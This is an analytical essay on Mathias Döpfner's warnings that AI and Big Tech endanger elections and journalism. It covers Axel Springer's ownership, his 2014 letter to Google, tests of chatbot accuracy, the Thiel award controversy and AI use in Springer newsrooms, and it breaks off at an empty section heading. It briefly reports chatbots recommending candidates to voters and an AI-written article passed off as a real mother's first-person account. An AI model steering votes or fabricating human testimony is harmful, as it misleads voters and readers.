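# Mathias Döpfner on AI's risks to democracy, truth and a free press

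## Who Mathias Döpfner is and where the argument began

Mathias Döpfner (born 1963) is a German journalist and media executive. Since 2002 he has been chief executive of Axel Springer, the Berlin company that publishes the tabloid Bild, the daily Welt and the American news sites Politico and Business Insider. He is also one of its two main owners. He has warned since 2023 that generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request), together with the market power of a few technology firms, could undermine elections and democratic institutions. In response, he wants strong independent journalism and better legal protection for intellectual property. He made much of the same argument about Google in 2014, when he was already running a business that Google could hurt.

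Döpfner has a doctorate in musicology and began his career in 1982 as a music critic for the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, one of Germany's leading dailies. He later edited the Berlin weekly Wochenpost, then the Hamburg tabloid Hamburger Morgenpost and, from 1998, Die Welt. In 2000 he moved from the newsroom to Axel Springer's management board. He was also president of the BDZV, the association of German newspaper publishers, from 2016 to 2022. Döpfner was speaking and writing about freedom and digital technology well before he turned to AI. He lectured on the subject at the University of Cambridge in 2010, and his 2011 book, *Die Freiheitsfalle* ("The Freedom Trap"), ends with an analysis of the internet as both a platform for critics of authority and a tool that authorities can use to watch them.

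### What Axel Springer owns, and who owns it

The American private equity firm KKR and the Canadian pension investor CPP Investments held large stakes in Axel Springer for about five years. In April 2025 they took majority control of its classified-advertising businesses, the recruitment platform Stepstone and the property platform Aviv, and gave up their shares in the rest of the company. Axel Springer (2025) announced that Döpfner and Friede Springer, the widow of the company's founder, now held 95 percent of the shares between them. Axel Sven Springer, a grandson of the founder, and the Friede Springer Foundation own the remainder. Axios' *KKR, Axel Springer reach deal to break up the media giant* (2024) had put the pair's future share at 98 percent when the parties agreed the split, but it was 95 percent at completion. Rusbridger (2026), in *Mathias Döpfner*, a long and critical profile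 published in December, still describes Friede Springer, now 84, as co-owner.

The company calls itself family-owned, though Döpfner is not a member of the Springer family. Friede Springer chose him as her successor. In 2020 she sold him some shares, gave him others, and transferred to him the voting rights on those she kept, which in effect made him the company's owner as well as its manager.

The split also left the company more exposed to changes in the news business. Axios reported a value of €13.5 billion for the whole group and more than €10 billion for the classifieds alone, so roughly three quarters of the value left with the classifieds, apart from a ten percent stake that Axel Springer kept in each business. Axel Springer kept its journalism businesses (Bild, Welt, Politico, Business Insider, the newsletter company Morning Brew and a joint venture in Poland) and some marketing businesses,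 including the price-comparison site Idealo. The company is still doing well financially. PPC Land's *Axel Springer posts 29% EBIT jump in its first year* (2026) reports revenue of €2.2 billion for 2025 and an adjusted operating profit of €241.4 million, up 29.4 percent from 2024, though those totals include the marketing businesses.

Axel Springer's newest titles are two British newspapers, the Daily Telegraph and Sunday Telegraph, whose publisher it agreed to buy in March 2026 for £575 million. Its goal, according to Fortune's *Axel Springer strikes $766 million deal to buy the Telegraph* (2026), was to become the "leading center-right media outlet". The papers had lacked a settled owner since June 2023, when Lloyds bank took control of them to recover debts from the Barclay family. Tobitt (2026) recounts what followed in *Axel Springer promises 'AI-powered transformation' as it completes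 Telegraph deal*. A new law that bars foreign states from owning more than 15 percent of a British newspaper stopped a buyer with money from the United Arab Emirates. The American firm RedBird then bid and withdrew. The owner of the Daily Mail had a deal to buy the papers, but competition and public-interest inquiries delayed the sale long enough for Axel Springer, which owned little in Britain, to make a higher offer.

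Lisa Nandy, the British culture secretary, told parliament that she was not minded to intervene, and the purchase closed on 30 June 2026. It is the company's second-largest investment, after the roughly $1 billion it paid for Politico in 2021, according to Reuters' *Germany's Axel Springer closes acquisition of Telegraph Media Group*. Döpfner promised that day to continue "accelerating our AI-powered digital transformation". By October the Telegraph had begun a restructuring with job cuts, according to n-tv's *Global und KI* ("Global and AI", 2026).

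During the Emirati bid for the Telegraph, Fraser Nelson, then editor of the Spectator, called newspapers "a vital part of our democratic apparatus". Rusbridger now uses that line against the paper's new owner. Döpfner would agree with Nelson, but anyone who does has to ask who controls the newspapers as well as who controls the software.

### Between a publisher and its readers

A news publisher sells subscriptions to readers and sells readers' attention to advertisers, and for both it usually needs people to visit its own page or app. Very often, those visits depend on another company, such as a search engine that ranks links or a social network that picks what appears in a user's feed. When either changes its method, visits can fall within days, so the publisher can show fewer advertisements and fewer people see its subscription offers. The same company may also sell the publisher's advertising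 space, and it competes with the publisher for advertisers' budgets. Chatbots can also reduce visits. They run on large language models, a kind of generative AI trained on very large amounts of text, including news articles. A chatbot can give the substance of an article in its answer, and a reader satisfied with that answer has no need to follow a link. The publisher has then paid for the reporting but gets no visit to help it earn the money back.

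### The letter to Google

In April 2014 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, wrote in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung to defend his company against an earlier article in the newspaper, "Fear of Google". He mentioned Axel Springer several times and cited its cooperation with Google in selling advertising. Döpfner replied in the same newspaper on 17 April, in *An open letter to Eric Schmidt Why we fear Google* (2014). Axel Springer was in an awkward position because it was taking part in a European antitrust action against Google while using Google's software to sell leftover advertising space on its sites.

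Döpfner wrote that Google had 91.2 percent of the search market in Germany, 70 percent of it worldwide, and about 60 percent of German online advertising. Its annual profit of $14 billion was around twenty times Axel Springer's. When Google changed an algorithm, one Axel Springer subsidiary lost 70 percent of its traffic within a few days. He thought telling unhappy publishers to leave Google's listings was like telling an opponent of nuclear power to stop using electricity.

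Some of these figures are better evidence than others. If the search share is right, it is almost enough by itself to support the claim of dependence. The 70 percent loss is an anecdote, since Döpfner named neither the subsidiary nor the date. He hinted that Google had acted against a rival, writing that it was "certainly a coincidence" that the two competed, but offered no evidence. The story still illustrates how fast a ranking change can hurt a business, whatever the motive. He also wrote that Google made more profit in a quarter than Axel Springer took in revenue in a year, which was an overstatement. A quarter of Google's $14 billion annual profit is $3.5 billion, and Axel Springer's revenue for 2013 was about $3.9 billion.

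He also complained of a double standard. The German cartel office had long treated Bild as dominant and therefore blocked Axel Springer from buying the television group ProSiebenSat.1, although Bild had only 9 percent of print advertising. The argument is persuasive in debate but weaker legally, because regulators judge dominance within a particular market, and the relevant market for Bild was not necessarily all German print advertising.

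Döpfner's fears were partly about ordinary antitrust. He wrote that Google placed its own services above those of competitors even when fewer people used them, and that the higher place brought in visitors until the Google service became the more popular one. Publishers' associations and internet companies had complained to the European Commission four years earlier, and the Commission was now considering a settlement. Döpfner said it would let Google carry on and let the rivals it pushed down the page buy space in a new advertising window at the top, an arrangement he likened to protection money.

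The rest was political. Google could read people's email through Gmail, and since buying the company Nest it knew more about what they did at home. Döpfner asked whether competition can work at all when one party holds so much data, and whether third parties would manipulate consumers, "be it for economic or political interests". He recalled hearing Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, say at a conference that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear, and wrote that the head of the East German secret police could have said it too. (Axel Springer later gave Zuckerberg its award. Rusbridger lists Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and OpenAI's Sam Altman among the other winners, and reports that more than 120 employees protested when the investor Peter Thiel received it in 2026.)

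In the least convincing passage, Döpfner asked whether Google was planning a kind of superstate, beyond the reach of antitrust and privacy law. He based this on rumours in the press linking Google to large floating work sites, and on co-founder Larry Page's remark that he would like "some safe places" to try things that current law forbids. This evidence could not have supported more than a question.

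His demands were milder than his criticism. He wanted the Commission to reconsider the settlement, and he wanted Google to rank results by clear quantitative criteria, disclose every change to its algorithms, stop saving IP addresses, delete cookies after each session, and store customers' behaviour only when they asked for it. He observed that monopolies end through complacency, competition or politics, and he considered the first two unlikely in Google's case. He did not call for a breakup, but he advised Schmidt to practise restraint before "the first serious politician" called for one.

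Döpfner told Schmidt that he was writing as "a profiteer from Google's traffic" and from its automated advertising sales, and also as a potential victim of its power. Some of his readers had called this schizophrenic. He answered that one could also call it liberal, and that he knew of no comparable alternative and needed the money. Axel Springer already earned 62 percent of its profit from digital business. The admission makes it hard to see the publisher purely as a victim, but it supports his claim that the company depended on Google.

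### From search to AI

Several parts of Döpfner's later case already appear here. He objects to the concentration of power in a few technology firms, which control how people find information and who earns money from it. He complains that these firms use publishers' content and do not want to pay for it. He then extends his argument from market power to political power and appeals to Europe to act before dependence becomes permanent. He had been making this structural argument for a decade when he turned to AI and elections in an essay of April 2024.

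Döpfner does not mention elections in the letter, or disinformation, which is false information spread to deceive. In 2014 he worried about which page came first in the search results, and readers could normally identify that page's publisher and hold it to account. When software composes the answer itself, readers may not be able to trace a statement to anyone responsible for it. Döpfner also says little in the letter about journalism as a protection for democracy. He mentions the free press in one sentence, contrasting it with the transparent citizens whom dictatorships prefer. Nor does he anticipate there that a publisher would put out machine-written articles of its own.

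The exchange between publishers and technology companies has also changed. Google used publishers' content and sent readers back, which is why Döpfner could call himself a profiteer. A company that trains an AI model on news articles does not have to send readers back, so payment for content, a side issue in 2014, had to become central to the argument. The companies involved have changed less. In the risk report for its 2024 accounts, Axel Springer warned of steadily growing competition from large technology groups, gave Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta (Facebook's) as examples, and described them as world leaders in services based on AI.

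### The publisher's interest

A publisher gains if AI companies must pay for news. Axel Springer already has a licensing deal with OpenAI, which pays to use its articles, and any law that makes such payment harder to avoid would strengthen its position in the next negotiation. The company openly lobbies for such laws. In its entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), it asks for "AI-proof" copyright law and argues that training generative AI commercially on content without giving rights holders a share of the value violates the basic idea of copyright. It also wants competition law to keep restraining firms that dominate across several markets. The company reported lobbying costs of just over €300,000 for 2025 and about five full-time posts. That is little for a group of its size, but the sum covers only federal politics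 in Germany, and Axel Springer also belongs to the European Publishers Council and several other publishers' trade bodies.

Axel Springer wants capable, cheap AI for its own newsrooms, as its plans for the Telegraph show. It has good commercial reasons to object to the terms on which technology firms obtain its articles, but few to want the technology held back. Döpfner's warnings are therefore likely to be most specific about copyright and market power, where his company could gain.

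All this is a reason to check the argument, but it does not refute it. Google's share of German search was the same no matter who quoted it, and a publisher that loses 70 percent of a site's traffic may know something about dependence that an outsider does not. Checking matters most where the public good and the publisher's revenue appear to coincide, above all in the assumption that money from AI companies would be spent on reporting.

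## The warning that AI could undermine elections and institutions

Ten years after his letter to Eric Schmidt, Döpfner published a second essay about Google in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung. There was no longer any need to be afraid of Google, he wrote in April 2024, because Google had already won. He dwells on what that victory did to publishers before he turns to AI and elections. Going by Heise's *Axel Springer CEO*, a German technology site's summary of the essay, the argument has six steps:

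1. Google has largely absorbed the revenue of publishers and the creative industries. Its parent, Alphabet, took in $300 billion in 2023, 75 percent of it from advertising, and the stock market valued the group at $2 trillion.
2. With few exceptions, digital journalism no longer pays.
3. Social media has largely taken over as people's source of information.
4. Fake news has become a normal part of campaigns and elections. Meanwhile Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, has downgraded more and more countries for seventeen years in a row.
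5. Large language models have made the old idea of copyright obsolete, and in this market Google faces only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft.
6. AI and "the development of market conditions" therefore have the potential to "undermine and destroy" every party, every politician and every election, along with "all democratic institutions".

Despite his warning, Döpfner had some hope. He thought politicians had reacted weakly while the dispute was mainly about markets, but would resist losing their own power. He therefore expected them to set limits on the AI companies if the companies did not restrain themselves. His warning about elections and institutions gives politicians a selfish reason to care about copyright.

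He made the same point in London that month, at the World News Media Congress of INMA, an international association of news publishers. Ponsford (2024), in *Why Axel Springer CEO Mathias Dopfner made 'pact with the devil'*, published on 26 April in the trade journal Press Gazette, quotes him as saying that politicians felt new rules were urgent because "bots have the potential to undermine all democratic institutions". He also said language models could "completely destroy media as we know it" or bring a new beginning, and he urged his audience to use them to cut costs and do better journalism.

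### How well the steps hold

Seventy-five percent of $300 billion is $225 billion a year, nearly a hundred times Axel Springer's entire revenue in 2025. The figure shows how large Google is, but not who used to receive this money. Some of Google's advertisers never bought space in a newspaper. Newspapers also lost classified advertisements to specialised websites, some of which Axel Springer itself owned through Stepstone and Aviv. Döpfner's better evidence is the three competition fines that the European Commission imposed on Alphabet, which totalled €8 billion and, he says, changed nothing. That is roughly 3 percent of one year's revenue, so he is probably right that fines of this size do not restrain such a company.

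The essay's claim that journalism no longer pays depends heavily on the qualifier "with few exceptions", since Döpfner runs some profitable publications. In the news agency dpa's interview *Springer-Chef Döpfner* (2026), he called the Telegraph a highly profitable company with almost a million digital subscribers. The claim may still be accurate for smaller publishers without a famous name.

Döpfner's claim about social media is overstated, at least for people who still visit news sites. Lewandowski (2026), in a talk on search engines and AI answers, described search as one of the most important sources of traffic for news, if not the most important. Search engines supply about a third of visits to the sites of the Frankfurter Allgemeine, the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Die Zeit and the broadcaster ZDF, but only 17 percent at Bild. These figures leave out people who read news inside a social network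 without clicking through, so they can't settle whether Döpfner is right overall. They do show that Bild, Axel Springer's biggest German title, depends on Google much less than those competitors do.

Döpfner's warning about a duopoly has held up worst. In August 2024, four months after the essay, the American judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised online search, which supports what Döpfner had been arguing for ten years. But Mehta later concluded that AI would bring Google new competition and that the company therefore did not need to change much, according to a Los Angeles Times article carried by Magzter. Döpfner had expected AI to make the authorities tougher on Google, but in this case it gave a court a reason to be more lenient. Mehta's view of competition also looks closer to the market of 2026, in which voters can put their questions to Anthropic's Claude and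 several other chatbots besides those of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. A handful of companies can still hold a great deal of power, though, and Google can show its own AI answers to everyone who uses its search engine.

The Freedom House ratings provide very little support for a case against AI. Counting back from 2024, the seventeen years of decline began around 2007, well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Other causes must explain nearly all of the decline. Walter Thurnherr, a former federal chancellor of Switzerland, said in a lecture in Basel that nobody needs AI to harm a democracy because everyday stupidity is enough, though he allowed that this might change in future (Thurnherr, 2024).

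Döpfner, too, gives a political explanation when he talks about politics. Knauth (2026), in *Springer-Chef Döpfner über Medien*, reports his view that Germany's political centre has grown weak and has partly failed. He said the only way to stop a further drift to the fringes was to make the centre more competent, credible and successful. He could fairly reply that a long decline leaves democracies easier to damage. AI would then be an extra strain on already weak institutions, which is a more modest and more plausible claim than the one in the essay.

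Döpfner's conclusion is hard to test. It covers "every election" and "all democratic institutions", but it claims only a "potential" effect, with no date or probability. An election that goes smoothly therefore doesn't count against it, and a troubled one supports it only if someone can work out what AI contributed. Because he pairs AI with market conditions, evidence about AI alone could not refute the conclusion either.

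Döpfner also does not explain how a chatbot would ruin an election, though he hints at an answer in his remark about bots. Google's revenue, the finances of journalism, social media and fake news were all familiar subjects before generative AI, and what he says about language models concerns copyright and competition.

### Deception, error and the loss of reporting

Döpfner's warning covers at least three dangers. People could use AI to deceive voters on purpose, chatbots could misinform voters by accident, and chatbots could take so many readers away from publishers that too few reporters remain to find out what is true. Lewandowski describes how this loss of readers can start on an ordinary Google results page, where the AI answer appears at the top, the design draws attention to it, and the other results move down.

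Döpfner treats lost reporting jobs, poor chatbot answers and deliberate lies as one problem, but they call for different remedies. Paying publishers for their articles, which is what he mainly wants, might keep reporters in work. It might also improve chatbots' answers a little, if AI companies use the articles they pay for. It would not stop a political party or foreign government from lying.

Disinformation can change an election only if someone produces it, puts it in front of voters and convinces them, and they then vote differently or stay at home. Generative AI makes it very cheap to produce in almost any language. But if the hard part is getting voters to notice and believe it, another thousand fake articles may achieve next to nothing. Bots are the best answer to this objection, and Döpfner was right to single them out, because software that can pose as a person and argue with one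 voter at a time might win both attention and belief.

Matthias Kettemann, a German legal scholar, doubts the common claim that disinformation threatens democracy. "Democracy is resilient," he says in an interview excerpted in Leibniz-HBI's *We Do Not Have to Sound the Death Knell for Democracy* (2025). He argues that digital technology has changed how people communicate over twenty years, but that the process by which people form public opinion still largely works. He cites findings he published in *Information Ecosystems and Troubled Democracy*, a global synthesis of research on new media, AI and data governance.

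A synthesis is a useful check on alarm because a single frightening case counts for little in it. But it is only as recent as the studies it draws on, and the interview dates from the beginning of 2025. Kettemann makes a broad judgement about two decades and does not claim to measure how AI affected votes in any particular country. He and Döpfner partly disagree about the starting point. Döpfner assumes that the world is in a "democratic recession", while Kettemann says nobody should treat a crisis of democracy as indisputable. Kettemann also says people should be neither afraid nor complacent. His verdict puts the burden of proof on anyone who speaks of destroying all democratic institutions, but it cannot rule out that bots much better than those of 2024 will do serious harm.

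### What chatbots get wrong

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised one of the largest tests so far of errors in AI assistants' answers about the news. According to EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed answers from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. There were 30 core questions, according to Radiodays Europe. In June and July 2025, journalists judged whether each of more than 3,000 answers was accurate, had proper sources, kept opinion apart from fact and gave enough context.

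The EBU–BBC study found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the AI assistants' answers. The Sofia Globe's *Study* reports that 31 percent had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20 percent had major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* includes the example of ChatGPT naming Francis as the current pope several months after his death.

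The 20 percent figure is more relevant to a warning about democracy than the 45 percent that made the headlines, because an answer with a missing source can still be true. Bad sourcing harms publishers, who lose credit and perhaps visits, and readers who try to check a claim. The judges worked for news organisations that compete with chatbots for audiences, which is a reason for some caution, though mistakes like the one about the pope do not depend on a judge's opinion. The EBU and BBC acknowledge that the assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study, and the companies have released newer models since the summer of 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to error rates today.

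Jean Philip De Tender, the EBU's media director, argues that such errors can put people off taking part in democracy, because people who do not know what to trust end up trusting nothing. This is plausible and would supply part of what the essay leaves out, but the journalists assessed the answers, not their effect on readers. The Reuters Institute, which surveys news audiences, also found that only 7 percent of online news consumers, and 15 percent of those under 25, got news from AI assistants in 2025.

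Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, testers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots practical questions about voting. McQue (2026) reported the results for the broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, 14 percent of the answers were wrong or out of date. Claude got one in three wrong, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7 percent wrong or outdated answers.

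Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test ran through its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

Fourteen percent is lower than the EBU's 20 percent, but the two tests used different questions, so the figures should not be compared. A wrong answer about voting is arguably worse than a garbled news story, because someone who believes the wrong deadline or polling place may lose their vote, even if no one meant to mislead them. Nobody knows how many voters acted on a bad answer, so the test cannot show that errors changed an election result. The spread between products is encouraging in one way. If some chatbots are wrong far less often than others on the same subject, much of the problem lies in how companies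 build and check them, which companies can fix.

McQue also reports that chatbots recommended candidates. Better fact-checking would not help with this, because a recommendation need not contain a false statement. If millions of people ask chatbots made by a few companies whom to vote for, those companies have a kind of influence that no newspaper owner has had, whether or not they want it. This influence is more relevant to Döpfner's worry about the concentration of power than the chatbots' error rates are.

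### The awards to technology leaders

Döpfner's company gives prizes to the people who hold much of that power. The company says its Axel Springer Award goes to outstanding individuals who "create and transform markets, shape culture and assume social responsibility", as quoted in Leipziger Zeitung's *And the 2026 Axel Springer Award goes to Peter Thiel* (2026). Two of the winners, Musk and Zuckerberg, each control a large social network of the kind that Döpfner says has displaced journalism. The essay names OpenAI and Microsoft as Google's only rivals in AI, and the heads of both companies, Altman and Satya Nadella, have also won the award.

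The winners are a varied group that includes the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and Shoshana Zuboff, the Harvard professor whose phrase "surveillance capitalism" Döpfner borrows in the essay. A person can also admire someone for building a dominant company and still want the law to restrain it. But the inclusion of "social responsibility" in the criteria is awkward, because Döpfner's essay describes an industry that will behave responsibly only under threat.

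Peter Thiel, the winner for 2026, was the most disputed choice. He co-founded PayPal and Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for armies, police forces and intelligence services, and he supported Donald Trump's first presidential campaign. Many journalists know him for his part in a lawsuit against Gawker, a website that had outed him as gay in 2007. TheWrap's *Peter Thiel, Who Secretly Bankrolled Gawker Lawsuit, to Receive Axel Springer Award* (2026) recounts how he secretly paid for the wrestler Hulk Hogan's privacy suit against the site. Hogan won $140 million in court, and Gawker went bankrupt. Thiel had a real grievance, but one rich technology investor had still brought down a publisher without using AI.

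Axel Springer defended the award as a matter of free speech. When it announced the prize in July, the company said that opponents had "attacked and vilified" Thiel for his views, and it promised "critical engagement" with his ideas. That is a good argument for interviewing or debating Thiel, but a prize honours the person who receives it.

Döpfner's own defence went further. In dpa's *Peter Thiel* (2026), he called Thiel, who was born in Frankfurt, probably by far the most influential German of our time and a particularly courageous dissenter. He regards Palantir as a protector of democracy, not a threat to it, and said that without a company like it, democracy around the world would be in much greater danger. He may be right where democratic states need the software against armed enemies or terrorists, but that does not address who controls the information voters see or answer the complaint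 about Gawker.

The employees who protested, from Politico and Business Insider, had written to Döpfner earlier that week. Several hundred people demonstrated outside the ceremony in Berlin on 24 September. Döpfner mocked the protests on stage, saying there would probably have been none if he had invited antisemites, Islamists or the heads of crime clans instead. Thiel told the audience that much of the press had become a "left-wing hate factory". Brussels Signal's *Peter Thiel calls much of the media a 'left-wing hate factory'* (2026) reports that he also called the media landscape "nowhere near as free as we would like it to be". Darcy (2026) writes in *Döpfner's Thiel Tribute* that Döpfner sat silently through Thiel's attack on the press.

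A little of the promised critical engagement came from Bari Weiss, the editor-in-chief of CBS News, who gave the speech in Thiel's honour. Grimberg (2026), in *Deutschland, ein Springer-Märchen*, quotes her as saying that she considers the press indispensable to liberal democracy and that she and Thiel disagree about this. She counted it as a win for her side that he was accepting a prize from an institution that stands for press freedom.

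Rusbridger, a former editor of the Guardian, finds it strange for a publisher to celebrate Thiel, whom journalists associate with lawsuits against the press. He adds that Thiel has since invested in Objection.ai, which critics regard as a means of intimidating reporters. He also quotes Darcy, who judged that Döpfner was less interested that evening in debating Thiel's views than in "further ingratiating himself with the MAGA movement".

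Döpfner's motives are hard to prove, and the evidence is mixed. Status, the news site where Darcy writes, reported that Axel Springer offered around $120 million for Weiss's conservative opinion site, The Free Press, and interpreted the bid as part of an effort to look friendlier to Trump. Axel Springer denies having tried to recruit Weiss. If Döpfner did want favour in Washington, he had not won much for Politico, which the Trump administration had just expelled from the White House along with two television networks. Grimberg notes that the expulsion did not come up at the ceremony. That was a strange omission for someone who warns that democratic institutions are in danger, especially since Politico's reporters work for him.

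The argument over Palantir in Germany also resembles Döpfner's old complaint more than he seems to notice. Four German states have chosen its software for their police, and critics there object to depending on an American company and question how safe the data is. Döpfner raised both objections against Google in 2014. Axel Springer is itself a Palantir customer, as Palantir advertises on its website. The Leipziger Zeitung concludes that the publisher's entire business runs on Thiel's software, but the advertisement doesn't prove this. Palantir does promise in it to provide insights into how readers behave, and Döpfner once asked Google not to store its customers' behaviour without their consent.

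## Journalism as the safeguard, and the dispute over AI-written articles

Döpfner's main safeguard against these dangers is journalism. In a memo to Axel Springer's staff in early 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, he wrote that AI could make independent journalism "better than it ever was—or simply replace it". *The CEO of one of the world's biggest media companies* (Daniel, 2023) reports that he expected AI to gather breaking news faster than any human could, making many journalists' jobs obsolete. He expected investigations, exclusive stories and original commentary to keep their value, along with a reporter's ability to judge people's "true motives". He also announced significant job cuts in production, layout, proofreading and administration, though not yet among editorial staff.

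Later that year he was more optimistic in a CNN interview, which MediaPost's *Axel Springer CEO Sees AI As A Friend, Not An Enemy* quotes at length. He called AI a "potential friend" of journalism and said publishers could use bots for the boring work: translation, technical production, fact-checking and, "to a certain degree", aggregating information that is already public. Reporters could then concentrate on the essence of the business, which he defined as "To find out something that was not supposed to be found out." He added that a publisher who used AI only to save money would be making a big mistake.

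### Why original reporting would matter more

If he is right about this division of labour, text costs almost nothing to produce, and any number of websites and chatbots can retell a story within minutes of its publication. But someone has to uncover the story first. If a minister hides a payment, someone has to persuade an insider to talk, obtain the documents, put the accusation to the minister and risk a lawsuit by publishing it. Voters, prosecutors or parliament can act only after that. AI can help with parts of this work, such as searching a leaked archive, but an insider who could lose a job for talking will usually want to know and trust the person listening. Original reporting would therefore be the scarce part of the news, and better chatbots could not replace it.

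This is the most persuasive part of Döpfner's position, and it doesn't depend on his more dramatic predictions about elections. "Only those who create the best original content will survive," he wrote in the memo, but creating it may not be enough. The reporting that democracy needs most is expensive to produce, and a rival can retell an exclusive story for free as soon as it appears.

Fact-checking is the one job on Döpfner's list of boring tasks that may be unsuited to AI. Software can compare a claim with published sources, but it may repeat their mistakes, and some claims can only be checked by calling someone. Two years after the interview, the EBU–BBC testers found major inaccuracies in a fifth of AI assistants' answers. Newer models may well do better, but a newsroom that cuts proofreaders and lets software check the facts has fewer people to notice the software's mistakes.

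Beginners have also learned the job by doing routine work. Vera Katzenberger, a media researcher at Leipzig University, tells her students to treat AI as a tool, not a substitute for their own abilities. In DW's *AI scandal rocks the German media* (2026), she warns that their professional development may suffer "if AI does the thinking for them". Döpfner's plan needs a steady supply of experienced investigators, and it isn't clear where they would come from if machines did all the simpler work.

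Döpfner used to be less worried about jobs. In June 2018, he told a technology conference that articles written by software were doing "exactly the opposite" of taking journalists' jobs, according to Arab News' *'Robo-journalism' no threat to journalist jobs, says Axel Springer CEO* (2018). He was talking about automated reports on lower-league football matches, which Axel Springer could not have afforded to cover with reporters. The company had 2,888 journalists in 2016 and 2,867 in 2017, so the software had at least not caused mass redundancies. A later trade report presents the 2018 remark as new.

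Language models can do far more than report football scores, and in June 2023 his company's newspaper Bild planned to cut several hundred jobs, partly because of AI. Fortune (2023) quotes an email in which Axel Springer told staff it would part with colleagues whose tasks "in the digital world are performed by A.I. and/or automated processes". The cuts are compatible with the CNN interview if the savings pay for more reporting. But the savings could also go to profits, and the company did not commit to a number of investigative reporters in either the email or the interview.

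### "An intellectual crisis"

In 2026 Döpfner gave a rather different explanation of the media's problems at a London conference of the Alliance for Responsible Citizenship (ARC), an international network with many conservative politicians, writers and business people. Statement's *Matthias Döpfner at ARC*, a sympathetic account, reports him as saying that the internet, social media, AI and digital platforms did not cause the crisis. "The media crisis and the journalistic crisis is an intellectual crisis," he said. He said many outlets had lost trust because they mixed journalism with activism, became predictably partisan and lectured their readers.

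Döpfner wants publishers to declare their values. "There is no neutral journalism, it doesn't exist, it's made by human beings," he said, and he considers it dishonest to claim otherwise. Axel Springer's published principles support freedom and the rule of law, Israel's right to exist, the transatlantic alliance and the market economy, and they reject extremism and discrimination. Döpfner also wants less activism. He told the audience "Profit first, and proudly so," and wants news organisations to live on what they earn, because they would lose their independence if they took money from the state, foundations or philanthropists.

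Declared values help readers allow for a publisher's bias, but they can also make an outlet predictable, which was one of Döpfner's complaints. He sees room in the United States for a moderate conservative voice and hopes the Telegraph can be that voice. That aim is legitimate, but a newspaper that chooses its politics to fill a gap in the market will be under commercial pressure to keep pleasing those readers. Döpfner doesn't explain how to tell a firmly held value from activism, and editors he regards as activists might say they too are only being honest about their values.

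Profit protects a newspaper from governments and donors more than from other companies. Döpfner himself made this point in 2014, when Axel Springer was profitable but still depended on Google. Some useful checks on AI have also come from organisations he would not count as independent. Public broadcasters ran the EBU–BBC study, and a nonprofit tested chatbots before the American midterms.

Döpfner's ARC speech is hard to reconcile with his 2024 essay, in which he wrote that Google had absorbed publishers' revenue and that AI threatened democratic institutions. The best way to reconcile them is to suppose that journalism has lost trust and revenue for separate reasons. Editors may have driven readers away by preaching to them, while search engines and social networks took the advertising. Each loss also makes the other worse. A newspaper that has lost its advertising needs subscribers, but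 people won't pay for a newspaper they distrust, and a reader with no loyalty to any newspaper has little reason to look beyond a chatbot's answer. AI could then be a serious future danger without having caused the present crisis.

That is a reasonable position, and probably closer to the truth than either the speech or the essay alone. But Döpfner did not put it that way at ARC. He spoke of the "media crisis" as well as the journalistic one, and ruled out the platforms as a cause, though he had blamed them for a decade. If the crisis is intellectual, the remedy is better editors, and lawmakers have less reason to protect publishers from technology firms. His political demands therefore depend on the economic explanation being true as well.

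### AI in Axel Springer's newsrooms

On 16 July 2025 Döpfner told Axel Springer's employees, in a meeting streamed worldwide from Berlin, that AI was bringing about "the biggest change in modern civilization". Darcy (2025), in *Axel Springer's A.I. Edict*, summed up the message as an order that every employee must use AI. MediaPost's *Axel Springer Tells Staff They Only Have To Explain* quotes him as saying, "You only have to explain if you didn't use AI."

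His examples were preparing a presentation and analysing a document, and he meant an explanation given inside the company. The rule therefore does not require anyone to publish machine-written articles or to hide them from readers. But a reporter who thinks a tool is too unreliable for a particular story now has to defend that judgement to a manager, while a colleague who trusts it too much has nothing to explain. This is harmless enough for translations, but for the investigations Döpfner values most, it seems reporters should have to justify using the tool rather than avoiding it.

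A month earlier he had told about a hundred executives that the company needed a fast-growing, high-margin business outside journalism and marketing, which he called "a third pillar as a strategic hedge". A hedge is sensible for a company that has just given up its classifieds, but it also suggests that he is less sure journalism can pay for itself than he sounded at ARC.

In March 2026 the German Press Council (Deutscher Presserat), the self-regulatory body that judges complaints about print and online media, publicly censured Business Insider's German site over an AI-written article. The site had published it under a woman's name as the first-person account of a mother who worked from home with a toddler and found the job fulfilling but lonely. In *Rügen für Sylt-Video, KI-Bericht und Schleichwerbung* (2026), the council said the site had seriously breached its duty of care, violated the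 rules on truthfulness and corrections, and greatly damaged the credibility of the media. The editors had already deleted the article by the time of the censure.

Business Insider had already had a similar problem. In August 2025, it and the technology magazine Wired removed features by a freelance writer called Margaux Blanchard over concerns that they were probably AI-generated fiction (Tobitt, 2025, *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles*). No link between the two cases has been confirmed, and Blanchard's editors may simply have been deceived, as those at several other publications were.

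Two cases are little evidence of how often AI goes wrong at a company that publishes thousands of articles. People there made plenty of mistakes too. Five of the 19 censures the Press Council issued at its March meetings went to Bild, for such things as identifying people it should not have and treating a defendant as guilty before the verdict. The council mentions AI in none of the five. Anyone who relies on journalism to protect democracy has to take these failures into account as well.

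### The Voigt affair

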